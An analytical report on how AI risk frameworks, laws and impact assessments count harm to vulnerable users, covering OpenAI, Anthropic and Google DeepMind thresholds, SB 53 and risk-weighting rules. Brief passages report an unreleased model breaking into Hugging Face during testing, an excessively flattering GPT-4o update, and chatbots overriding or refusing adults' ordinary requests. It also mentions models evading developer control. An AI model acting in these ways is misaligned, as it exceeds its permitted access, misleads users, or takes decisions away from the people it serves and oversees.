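Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to help make decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire about the project, the algorithm, the data and the likely effects of the decision. Each answer adds points, and the total as a share of the maximum determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points for its precautions can deduct 15% from its score.

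One question is whether the clients in this line of business are particularly vulnerable, and a "yes" adds three points. Suppose the maximum score is a round 200 and a benefits eligibility system scores 99 on all the other questions. A "yes" would raise its total to 102.

| | Clients not vulnerable | Clients vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 99 | 102 |
| Share of maximum | 49.5% | 51% |
| Impact level | II | III |
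| Share after the 15% deduction | 42% | 43% |
| Impact level after the deduction | II | II |

In this case the answer matters because a human must make the final decision at Level III, while at Level II the system can decide without one. But the example is right at the boundary between the two levels. If the other answers had totaled 80 or 120 points, the three extra points would not have changed the level, and even here the deduction for precautions cancels their effect. The questionnaire adds points for vulnerability, whereas CalEnviroScreen multiplies by it. If having vulnerable clients multiplied the 99 points by 1.5, the score would be 148.5, or 74%, and the system would stay at Level III even after the deduction.

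Three points probably understate the role of vulnerability, because other questions cover how the decision affects people's health and finances, how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. An official thinking of the tenant would score these higher than one thinking of a claimant with savings, and the tool doesn't specify which person to consider.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, takes a less numerical approach. In November 2024 its committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first study the system and the setting where people will use it, then consult those it may affect, paying particular attention to people in vulnerable situations. They judge each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is), scope (how many people it affects),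 reversibility and probability, and then plan how to prevent or reduce it.

Rating scale and scope separately helps small groups. If a wrongful refusal causes a few people to lose their homes, the harm is narrow in scope but large in scale and hard to reverse, and an assessor can't hide that in an average. HUDERIA's weakness is that it has no total score and no level at which a project must stop, so two careful assessors could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

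### Finding out who is vulnerable

A company can assess risks to vulnerable users without identifying them individually. It needs an estimate of how many there are and what the service does to them, which it can get from surveys, complaints and published research. Ofcom tells providers that its evidence on user groups can help even if they have no information about who their users are. A company needs to identify vulnerable users when it wants to treat them differently.

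Age is the easiest vulnerability to check, which probably explains why so many of these laws concern children. The UK government expects that many adults won't need a new check, because their account is more than 16 years old, has a credit card attached or uses an email address whose age has been verified. Others could have software estimate their age from their face. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, the best software misjudged ages in visa photos by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to separate most 12-year-olds from most 30-year-olds, but not 15-year-olds from 17-year-olds. Services often deal with this by asking anyone who looks under 25 for further proof, so the burden falls mostly on young adults.

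Companies can also infer vulnerability from how people use a service. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the hours when the person is active. If the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for teenagers, which adults can remove by proving their age. OpenAI did not give an error rate when it announced the system.

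Rare conditions are much harder to infer than age. OpenAI estimates that 150 in every 100,000 ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 of the 150 and about 1,000 others, so about one flag in eight would be right. That is accurate enough for sending a helpline number, but not for closing accounts or calling the police.

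The simplest method is to let people describe their relevant circumstances. The tenant could tell the chatbot that she has no savings, so the company wouldn't have to guess. But many people don't mention such things, and a child who wants access can enter a false date of birth. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could build profiles for only about a third of their participants, although some of the others may not have asked about health. Even when people disclose their circumstances, models often fail to use them.

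### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, tried most of these methods. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company after his suicide, which followed months of conversations with one of its characters. Other families also sued. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers but mostly relied on users to give their real age.

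On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended conversations by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit gradually. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. To find minors who had claimed to be adults, the company combined its own age prediction model with checks by outside firms such as Persona.

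The announcement gave no error rates, which affect how many adults are wrongly asked to prove their age and how many minors are missed. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 accounts registered as adult belong to minors. A model that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults would flag 45 minors and about 48 adults. More than half of the people asked to prove their age would be adults, and the model would miss five minors. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to minors, the model would flag nine minors and about 50 adults. The share of flagged users who are adults therefore rises as a company gets better at keeping minors out by other means.

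In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several of the families' lawsuits. No court ruled on what duties a chatbot company owes a vulnerable user, so the settlements left those duties unclear. It is also unclear whether the ban made teenagers safer. Some may have stopped using companion chatbots, but others may have moved to services with fewer safeguards. Judging by Ofcom's survey a year later, one company's restrictions did not stop British children from using chatbots.

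The company apologized to its teenage users for removing a feature that many of them valued. For a few, the characters may have been a main source of support, and losing them suddenly could itself be harmful. The daily limit partly addressed this risk by giving users four weeks to adjust.

### Privacy, stigma and paternalism

The most common objection to age checks is that a company has to investigate everyone to protect a minority. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, some of which had been submitted to appeal a decision about the user's age. A system built to protect young people had created a new risk for its users. Supporters of age checks reply that a company can confirm someone's age without documents and delete the data at once. This reduces the risk, but people still have to trust that the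 company has done it.

Health is more sensitive than age. A company that scans conversations for signs of psychosis or debt creates a record that an insurer, employer or lender would want. The danger arguably comes from storing the conclusion, since the chatbot has to process the conversation anyway. The company could use the conclusion to shape the next answer and then discard it. But some risks seem to build up over weeks, and a chatbot that keeps no information between conversations can't detect them.

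A label can also harm a user even if it never leaks. A chatbot that treats a user as mentally ill may become condescending or refuse ordinary requests, and models already give some groups worse answers. Users who expect this will hide their problems, which defeats the purpose of the label. Responding to circumstances instead of identities solves part of the problem. Knowing that someone has no savings or had surgery last week changes what good advice is, while knowing only that they are a "vulnerable person" gives little guidance. Canada's question has a similar advantage because it is about a program's clients in general and labels none of them individually.

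Paternalism is a weaker objection to rules for children, since most people accept that adults may restrict what children do. It is much stronger for rules that restrict adults with depression or debts, who have the same right to make decisions as anyone else. A chatbot that won't order beer for a user with alcohol use disorder may prevent a relapse, but it also overrides an adult's legal choice, and the user might be buying the beer for guests.

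A chatbot can protect vulnerable users without refusing to answer them. When someone asks about a notice that their benefits will stop, for example, it could always advise them to find out first whether payments can continue during an appeal. A poor claimant then gets the advice she needs without revealing that she is poor, and a claimant with savings loses nothing by reading it. When good advice for one person is dangerous for another, as a hard exercise plan is for someone with a weak heart, the chatbot has to ask about the user's circumstances, and the user can decide whether to answer.

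## What frontier developers' risk assessments count

Laws on platforms and companion chatbots apply to services that people use. Developers separately review the models behind those services to decide whether the models are safe to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for this decision. Each framework identifies a few dangerous abilities and sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer commits to extra safeguards. None requires the developer to identify which groups of people would be harmed.

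### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second if it could replace the rare specialists needed to invent a new one. Another covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a global catastrophe much more likely. The last covers models that could automate the work of top research teams, for example by replacing all of Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

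The policy covers catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It gives no number of deaths, but the newly invented weapons it describes could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. On December 2, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current version.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold, where a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, where it creates an unprecedented one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

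OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a threat that could reach the severe level. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused with the tools available around 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

A chatbot that made suicidal crises worse would meet several of these criteria. OpenAI already measures how its models respond to people in crisis, and a death can't be remedied. The definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to happen at once, so thousands of separate deaths could qualify. The chatbot would probably fail the novelty criterion, since people in crisis could already find dangerous encouragement online in 2021. It would also fit badly into a framework that measures what a model can do, because the harm comes from how the model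 tends to behave.

OpenAI's 2023 framework also tracked persuasion. The company removed that category in 2025, arguing that it didn't meet the new criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

Google DeepMind kept a similar category, harmful manipulation. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers it alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. This comes closer to covering harm through ordinary conversation than anything in the other two frameworks, but it applies only if the additional harm would be on a severe scale, which the framework doesn't define with a number.

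### What happens at a threshold

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If a model reaches Critical capability, the safeguards must also cover its development, and OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified those safeguards.

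The rule had its first test at the Critical level in 2026. In August OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached that threshold for cybersecurity and paused work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI added monitoring that uses about 20% more computing power. In September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described the safeguards required for release.

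Crossing a threshold therefore led to a pause and expensive precautions but didn't prevent the model's release. The next generation came out on November 17. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models rate Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still uses the same three categories.

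Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The research organization GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

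Anthropic can also pause releases for reasons outside its table of thresholds. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

Both companies also consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds when rivals' models are already available. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain stricter than the rival's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision.

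New Jersey's permit rule works in the opposite direction, because a heavy existing burden is a reason to refuse the next plant. The two approaches suit different hazards. A terrorist who already has one capable model gains little from a second, but a neighborhood breathes the smoke from both plants. The systems that act on the low-income tenant are more like the plants, since each makes its own decision about her.

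### The legal definitions

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can designate other models, partly based on how many users they have. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

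The Act's definition of systemic risk covers significant effects on the EU market that come from a model's reach, or from foreseeable damage to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the effects can spread at scale. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so a chatbot that worsened mental illness across Europe could qualify.

The code of practice, a voluntary document that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, shows providers how to comply. It requires them to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, and the code lists the vulnerability of particular groups and interactions with other AI systems among the factors that can increase a risk. A provider that took both factors seriously would be partway to a population-based assessment, but each provider decides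 for itself which additional risks are systemic.

The code is stricter about harm to individuals after release. A provider must report within 10 days if its model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to one person's death, and within 15 days if it led to serious harm to someone's physical or mental health.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

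- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both laws with one document. It uses California's figures but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries. Its four risk categories match those in the European code, but it describes harmful manipulation in terms of influence operations and election interference, so a lonely user's dependence on a chatbot doesn't clearly fit. OpenAI (2026) published the document in May and says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

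| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage | Single incident required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | No figure | No figure | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No figure | No figure | No |
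| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | No figure | No |

### How concentrated harm stays below the line

Suppose that in one year a frontier model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, and 60 people die in a region of 6 million. In the same year, a chatbot's advice about fasting leads to 100 deaths among its 20,000 users with serious eating disorders.

| | Cyberattack | Fasting advice |
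|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 6,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Deaths in the year | 60 | 100 |
| Deaths in the largest single incident | 60 | 1 |
| Each exposed person's chance of dying | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Above SB 53's line of 50 people | Yes | No |

The fasting advice kills more people and is 500 times as dangerous to each person exposed, but only the cyberattack counts as catastrophic under SB 53. Each death from the advice is a separate incident with one victim. Lowering the threshold from 50 people to one wouldn't change this, because bad diet advice isn't among the three kinds of conduct that the law covers.

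These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that chatbot advice kills at such a rate. But a smaller effect could exist and be very hard to detect. If bad answers raised the yearly risk of death by one in 10,000 for a million ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning, 100 more of them would die a year, one at a time and in many countries. Good answers could equally prevent 100 deaths without anyone noticing.

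Financial thresholds are also harder to reach when the people harmed are poor, because they have little money to lose. If the same wrong advice cost 300,000 families $3,000 each in benefits, the total would be $900 million. That is below SB 53's threshold even if a court treated it all as one incident, while a cyberattack that cost one large company $1.1 billion would be above it. OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars is much higher. If each of the 92 million low-income Americans in TechTonic Justice's count lost $2,000, the total would be $184 billion, which might still not reach it.

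### What developers test for particular users

Developers do test for some of these harms, and they publish results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on how the model responds to users under 18. Its health section includes simulated conversations about mental health in which the user tries to draw out a bad response. Both are separate from the section on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, includes another mental health test, MentalHealthBench.

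Neither the model safety section nor the health section of the Astra card has a heading for users who write in languages other than English. OpenAI's original GPT-5 card compared languages using translated exam questions, which test whether a model can answer the same factual questions in Yoruba as in English but don't test whether it gives safe advice in both. This matters because some models have given worse answers to users with weaker English.

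The published results usually compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18 than GPT-5.6 Sol did. About a month after Astra's system card came out, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk, as Bonifacic reported. Both findings could be right, since a product can improve and still not be good enough for a 13-year-old. Neither a comparison with the previous model nor a single average for everyone under 18 can show whether it is good enough for that age.

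Anthropic runs similar tests. In December 2025 it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of simulated longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 56% for Claude Opus 4.1. The company's scaling policy contains no threshold for judging whether 86% is enough.

### Whether a bad result can stop a release

The best evidence comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and updated on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the two versions on prompts chosen for their difficulty. The share of unacceptable answers fell from 49% to 2% on prompts about emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, and from about one in eight to one in fifteen on prompts from users who intended to harm themselves. Such failures are much rarer in ordinary conversations.

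OpenAI created the tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies for the October update, so it couldn't have used them to block the August release. The weaker version had been in use for seven weeks when the improved one replaced it. OpenAI said at the time that it would add both tests to its standard checks for future models.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The following month it promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad "personality" as reasons to block a launch, even without precise measurements. It didn't name a score that would block a launch, and it released GPT-5 three months later.

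A company can choose to delay a release because of a poor result on these mental health tests, but neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy requires it to. By contrast, when Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a tracked risk, a published rule required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before continuing.

### Why developers concentrate on catastrophe

OpenAI says in a footnote that it set its threshold high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many harms below that threshold. Anthropic says it also considers risks that aren't catastrophic important. It deals with those through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and wants to keep the scaling policy focused on its most central measures.

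There is a good argument for focusing on catastrophic harms. A company can notice that its chatbot handles eating disorders badly and fix it, as OpenAI did with emotional reliance, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. Weapons knowledge is also easier to test before release, because the results depend mostly on the model. Harm from ordinary advice depends on who asks and what else is happening in their lives, which the developer may learn only after release. A framework that covered every harm might also draw attention away from the few that could kill millions.

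But fixing a model after release doesn't help the people it has already harmed. OpenAI's criterion of harm that can't be remedied applies to a death as much as to a pandemic, even if society can recover from the death and not the pandemic. The argument about focus justifies covering weapons and mental health in separate documents, but it doesn't justify giving only one of them thresholds, a named decision-maker and a duty to publish. Anthropic's usage policy mostly lists what customers may not do, so it does little for someone who follows every rule and gets dangerous advice.

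### Who experts consider vulnerable and responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. With pragmatic precautions, five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. The first two resemble risks that developers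 track. None of the three developers has a threshold for environmental harm or inequality, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions disruption to the global balance of power.

These percentages are averages of personal opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. They also note that the examples of catastrophe may not be equally bad. It is much easier to imagine unemployment causing a $100 billion loss than a million deaths, so the figure for inequality probably reflects financial losses more than deaths.

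The severity scale would treat the earlier example differently than SB 53 would. The scale has five levels. One to 99 casualties counts as "substantial", and 100 to a million deaths counts as "severe". If the experts added up separate cases, 100 deaths from fasting advice would be severe, but so would 900,000. The scale also doesn't record whether the victims came from one small group.

The experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", people whom AI decisions reach indirectly, as the most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, explains that vulnerability combined exposure with sensitivity, meaning how badly the hazard would harm the group. The tenant belongs to both groups, as a user of the chatbot and as someone affected by the other four systems. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose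 models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

As MIT acknowledges, this gap between who suffers and who must act is normal. Airline passengers, for example, don't maintain the aircraft. But in aviation, mandatory standards, inspections and liability give the responsible parties a reason to protect everyone else, and the equivalents for AI are new or missing. The study supports giving developers duties toward their users, but it is less useful for deciding whether some users need more protection than others. It rated people by their role, so the tenant is in the same category as a wealthy investor who uses the same chatbot.

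The question of how much risk is acceptable comes before any of this testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review led from Oxford, describes how an organization following established risk management first chooses its criteria, the kinds of harm it will emphasize and the people it will consult. Only then does it measure risks and compare them with the criteria. The review finds that frontier AI practices often conflict with this approach or may undermine it, and that experts don't agree on much of the underlying science. It doesn't propose specific solutions.

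One of the review's examples of a safety goal is that "no single failure shall cause loss of life". That is far stricter than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths, or even SB 53's threshold of 50. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably couldn't meet it, and neither could most medicines. But it shows that a criterion can protect one person as easily as a whole population. A developer that wants its assessment to count harm to a small group has to write that into the criteria at the start, because a test for weapons knowledge won't reveal such harm later.

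## Ways to weight risk that falls on a small group

Regulators and economists already use four rules for risk that falls unevenly, and a developer could borrow one of them as its criterion. The rules are to minimize total harm, to cap the risk to the people most at risk, to give extra weight to harm to people who are badly off, or to refuse to add to a burden that is already too heavy.

An invented case shows how the rules differ. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and one million of them are highly vulnerable because of illness or poverty. Each vulnerable user has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of dying as a result of the chatbot's advice, and each of the other 99 million has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The expected number of deaths a year is 100 in the vulnerable group and 99 among everyone else. Nobody has measured such risks for a real chatbot.

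### Minimizing the total

The simplest rule is to make aggregate risk as small as possible:

Aggregate risk = Σ (people in group × risk per person × severity)

Every harm in this case is a death, so all the harms are equally severe, and they total 199 a year. Suppose the developer has time to make only one of two fixes. The first would halve the risk to the vulnerable group and leave 149 deaths a year, and the second would halve the risk to everyone else and leave 149.5. The difference is far smaller than the error in any estimate of this kind, so an assessor who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer either fix.

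Standard cost-benefit analysis works the same way, multiplying expected deaths by a fixed amount per life. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reports that the EPA used about $8 million, which makes each fix worth about $400 million a year. The method counts every life equally and directs money to where it prevents the most deaths, but it doesn't show how concentrated the risk is. The average user's risk is about 1 in 500,000, while one user in a hundred faces a risk 50 times as high.

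### Capping the risk to the worst-placed group

A cap limits individual risk, however small the group that bears it:

Risk per person in the worst-placed group ≤ cap

If the cap is 1 in 100,000 a year, the average risk is well below it, but the vulnerable group's risk is ten times the cap. Halving that group's risk would still leave it at five times the cap. To comply, the developer would have to cut the group's original risk by 90%, which would reduce total deaths to 109. The cap would then require nothing more for the other 99 million users, although 99 of the 109 remaining deaths would be among them.

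EPA wrote an influential rule of this kind for benzene, which causes cancer. A court had told the agency to decide what risk was acceptable based only on health, and then to set a standard with an ample margin of safety, for which it could also consider cost. Under EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the person most exposed to a plant's emissions should generally have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting cancer from them. EPA calculates this risk for someone who breathes the highest modeled concentration 24 hours a day for 70 years. It also tries to keep the risk below 1 in 1,000,000 for as many people as possible.

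EPA considered using a single measure, either a limit of one cancer case a year in total or a limit on individual risk, but rejected both as incomplete. Even if nobody's individual risk is high, a pollutant that reaches enough people can cause many cases, so EPA also looks at the number of cases and how the risk is distributed. For one group of chemical plants, the most exposed person's risk was 2 in 100,000, and EPA expected about one case nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cost $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1%, so EPA did not require them.

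The cap is a presumption, and EPA can depart from it. In 2004 the agency considered a risk from coke ovens of 200 in a million, twice the usual limit, to be acceptable, according to the Federal Register's *National Emission Standards for Coke Oven Batteries* (2005).

EPA's figure is also a lifetime risk, so it is much stricter than a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000. Spread over 70 years, it comes to about 1 in 700,000 a year. If the chatbot's vulnerable users faced their current yearly risk for 70 years, about 0.7% of them would die from its advice, which is 70 times EPA's limit.

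Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that British nuclear regulators treat the yearly risk of death a plant poses to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. Radiation protection similarly keeps doses as low as reasonably achievable. In the invented case, the vulnerable group's risk is exactly at the upper British limit and the other users' risk is exactly at the lower one. A regulator that copied the British figures could therefore tolerate the chatbot if its developer had made every reasonable improvement, while one with a cap of 1 in 100,000 could not.

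These limits usually protect highly exposed people, who may not be highly vulnerable. But Koessler and colleagues cite an exception that considers vulnerability, which requires American oil and gas facilities to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

A developer could also meet a cap by redrawing the group. Suppose it defines vulnerability more broadly, adding 10 million ordinary users to the original million people. The group then has 110 expected deaths among 11 million people, or exactly 1 in 100,000, so the chatbot passes although nobody is any safer. This is another form of risk hacking, and the obvious protection is to have someone other than the developer define the groups before testing starts.

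Rheinberger and Treich raise a more basic objection, that such tolerability limits lack a good theoretical foundation and are therefore a weak basis for regulation. Many regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. A limit that suits a power plant may not suit a chatbot, since the two bring different benefits to the people at risk.

### Giving extra weight to people who are badly off

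A distributional weight multiplies the harm to each group before the assessor adds the groups together:

Weighted risk = Σ (weight × people in group × risk per person × severity)

If the vulnerable group has a weight of 3 and everyone else has a weight of 1, halving the vulnerable group's risk is worth 150 and halving everyone else's is worth 49.5. This makes the first fix the clear choice, but the two were so nearly equal before weighting that a weight of 1.1 would have been enough. The size of the weight matters only when protecting one group leaves the other worse off.

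In government appraisal, weights usually depend on income. The reasoning is that an extra dollar makes more difference to a poor person than to a rich one:

Weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^e

Here e is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At e = 0 everyone has a weight of 1. If the reference income is $60,000 and the low-income tenant earns $20,000, her weight is 3 at e = 1 and about 4.7 at e = 1.4. Someone who earns $120,000 has a weight of about 0.4 at e = 1.4.

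The US government briefly encouraged this method. In November 2023 the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analyzing regulations, and recommended an elasticity of 1.4. Agencies could make a weighted estimate their main one but always had to publish an unweighted one too (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The budget office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. In April its director also replaced the 2023 guidance on federal programs with the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

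Britain has moved the other way with a new edition of the *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging the costs and benefits of public projects, published in February. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes its stronger encouragement to use distributional weights where they are relevant. But London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* finds that the new edition restates the importance of distributional analysis without adding major new guidance.

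Economists don't agree on the elasticity. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 and uses 1.0 for discounting, which compares costs and benefits in different years. Those estimates would give the tenant a weight between 3 and 5.2.

Income weights work better for financial losses than for deaths. In the earlier example of poor families who lost $900 million in benefits, a weight of 4.7 would raise the loss to about $4.2 billion, well above SB 53's financial threshold. But the formula is little help in assessing the risk to a wealthy user with an eating disorder, who might be in far more danger from the chatbot than the tenant is.

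A weight can also double-count vulnerability if an assessor adds it because vulnerable people are more easily harmed. The figure of 100 deaths already reflects the vulnerable group's risk of death, which is 100 times as high as other users' risk. Multiplying by 3 adds the moral claim that each of those deaths matters more.

Concern about unequal risk doesn't by itself justify a weight of 3. Rheinberger and Treich describe a rule that gives priority to people with worse prospects by applying a curve, such as a square root, to each person's expected well-being. If well-being is 1 for a person who survives the year and 0 for one who dies, the vulnerable users' expected well-being is 0.9999 and the others' is 0.999999. These values are so close that the square-root rule gives the vulnerable group a weight of only about 1.00005. A much larger weight has to reflect something else, such as how badly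 the rest of the vulnerable users' lives are going.

### Allowing no added burden

New Jersey's permit law uses a test of existing burden. Applied to AI, the rule would be:

If a group's existing burden > comparison level, then added burden ≤ 0

New Jersey's test is the only one of the four rules that requires an assessor to look at the other systems that act on the same people. An assessor can calculate a total, a cap or a weighted sum for a single chatbot. To apply New Jersey's test to the tenant, the assessor would also have to know about her benefits system, her landlord's screening score and any other systems that act on her.

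For a chatbot, it is hard to decide what counts as "added". Suppose a new model replaces an older one that gave vulnerable users a 1 in 5,000 risk of death. The new model would pass because it would prevent 100 deaths a year in that group, even though its risk is ten times the cap. If the same chatbot were a new product for people who had never used one, it would add 100 deaths a year and fail, however much it helped everyone else. A developer would therefore want to describe every release as an update. New Jersey has a similar dispute over which facilities count as new.

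A regulator could instead put a price on an added burden and let the developer pay to reduce burdens elsewhere. Economists often infer such prices from how much less people pay for housing near pollution. Bakkensen warns that this may miss how much people want to avoid several stressors at once, partly because discrimination limits where they can live. The burden of automated decisions would be even harder to price because there is no housing market from which to infer it.

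### Where the four rules disagree

The rules conflict most when a change makes the chatbot better for most users but worse for a few. Suppose a third change cuts the risk to ordinary users by 60% but raises the risk to vulnerable users by 30%. This could happen if the developer made the chatbot more direct and less cautious.

| | Current chatbot | Halve vulnerable users' risk | Halve other users' risk | More direct chatbot |
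|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths among vulnerable users | 100 | 50 | 100 | 130 |
| Deaths among other users | 99 | 99 | 49.5 | 39.6 |
| Total deaths | 199 | 149 | 149.5 | 169.6 |
| Vulnerable group's risk compared with the cap | 10 times | 5 times | 10 times | 13 times |
| Weighted total, with a weight of 3 | 399 | 249 | 349.5 | 429.6 |
| Adds to the vulnerable group's burden | – | No | No | Yes |

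The more direct chatbot would cause 30 more deaths a year in a small, badly placed group and prevent 59 in a large one. It is better than the current chatbot when judged by total deaths, which would fall by about 29 a year, but worse under each of the other rules. Whether to release it depends on whether it is acceptable to cause the additional deaths in the small group to prevent more in the large one.

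The cap is less useful for judging the other two changes, because neither brings the vulnerable group below the cap. A strict regulator would reject both, although each would prevent about 50 deaths. A cap therefore works better as a trigger for more safety work than as a reason to refuse an improvement.

Regulators often combine rules. The EPA uses a presumptive cap, then considers cost and the number of people at risk. Rheinberger and Treich describe other regulators that discard any option with an intolerable risk, then run a cost-benefit analysis on the rest. A developer could similarly use a cap to decide which groups need attention first and total risk to choose among fixes.

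### Equal risk and catastrophe

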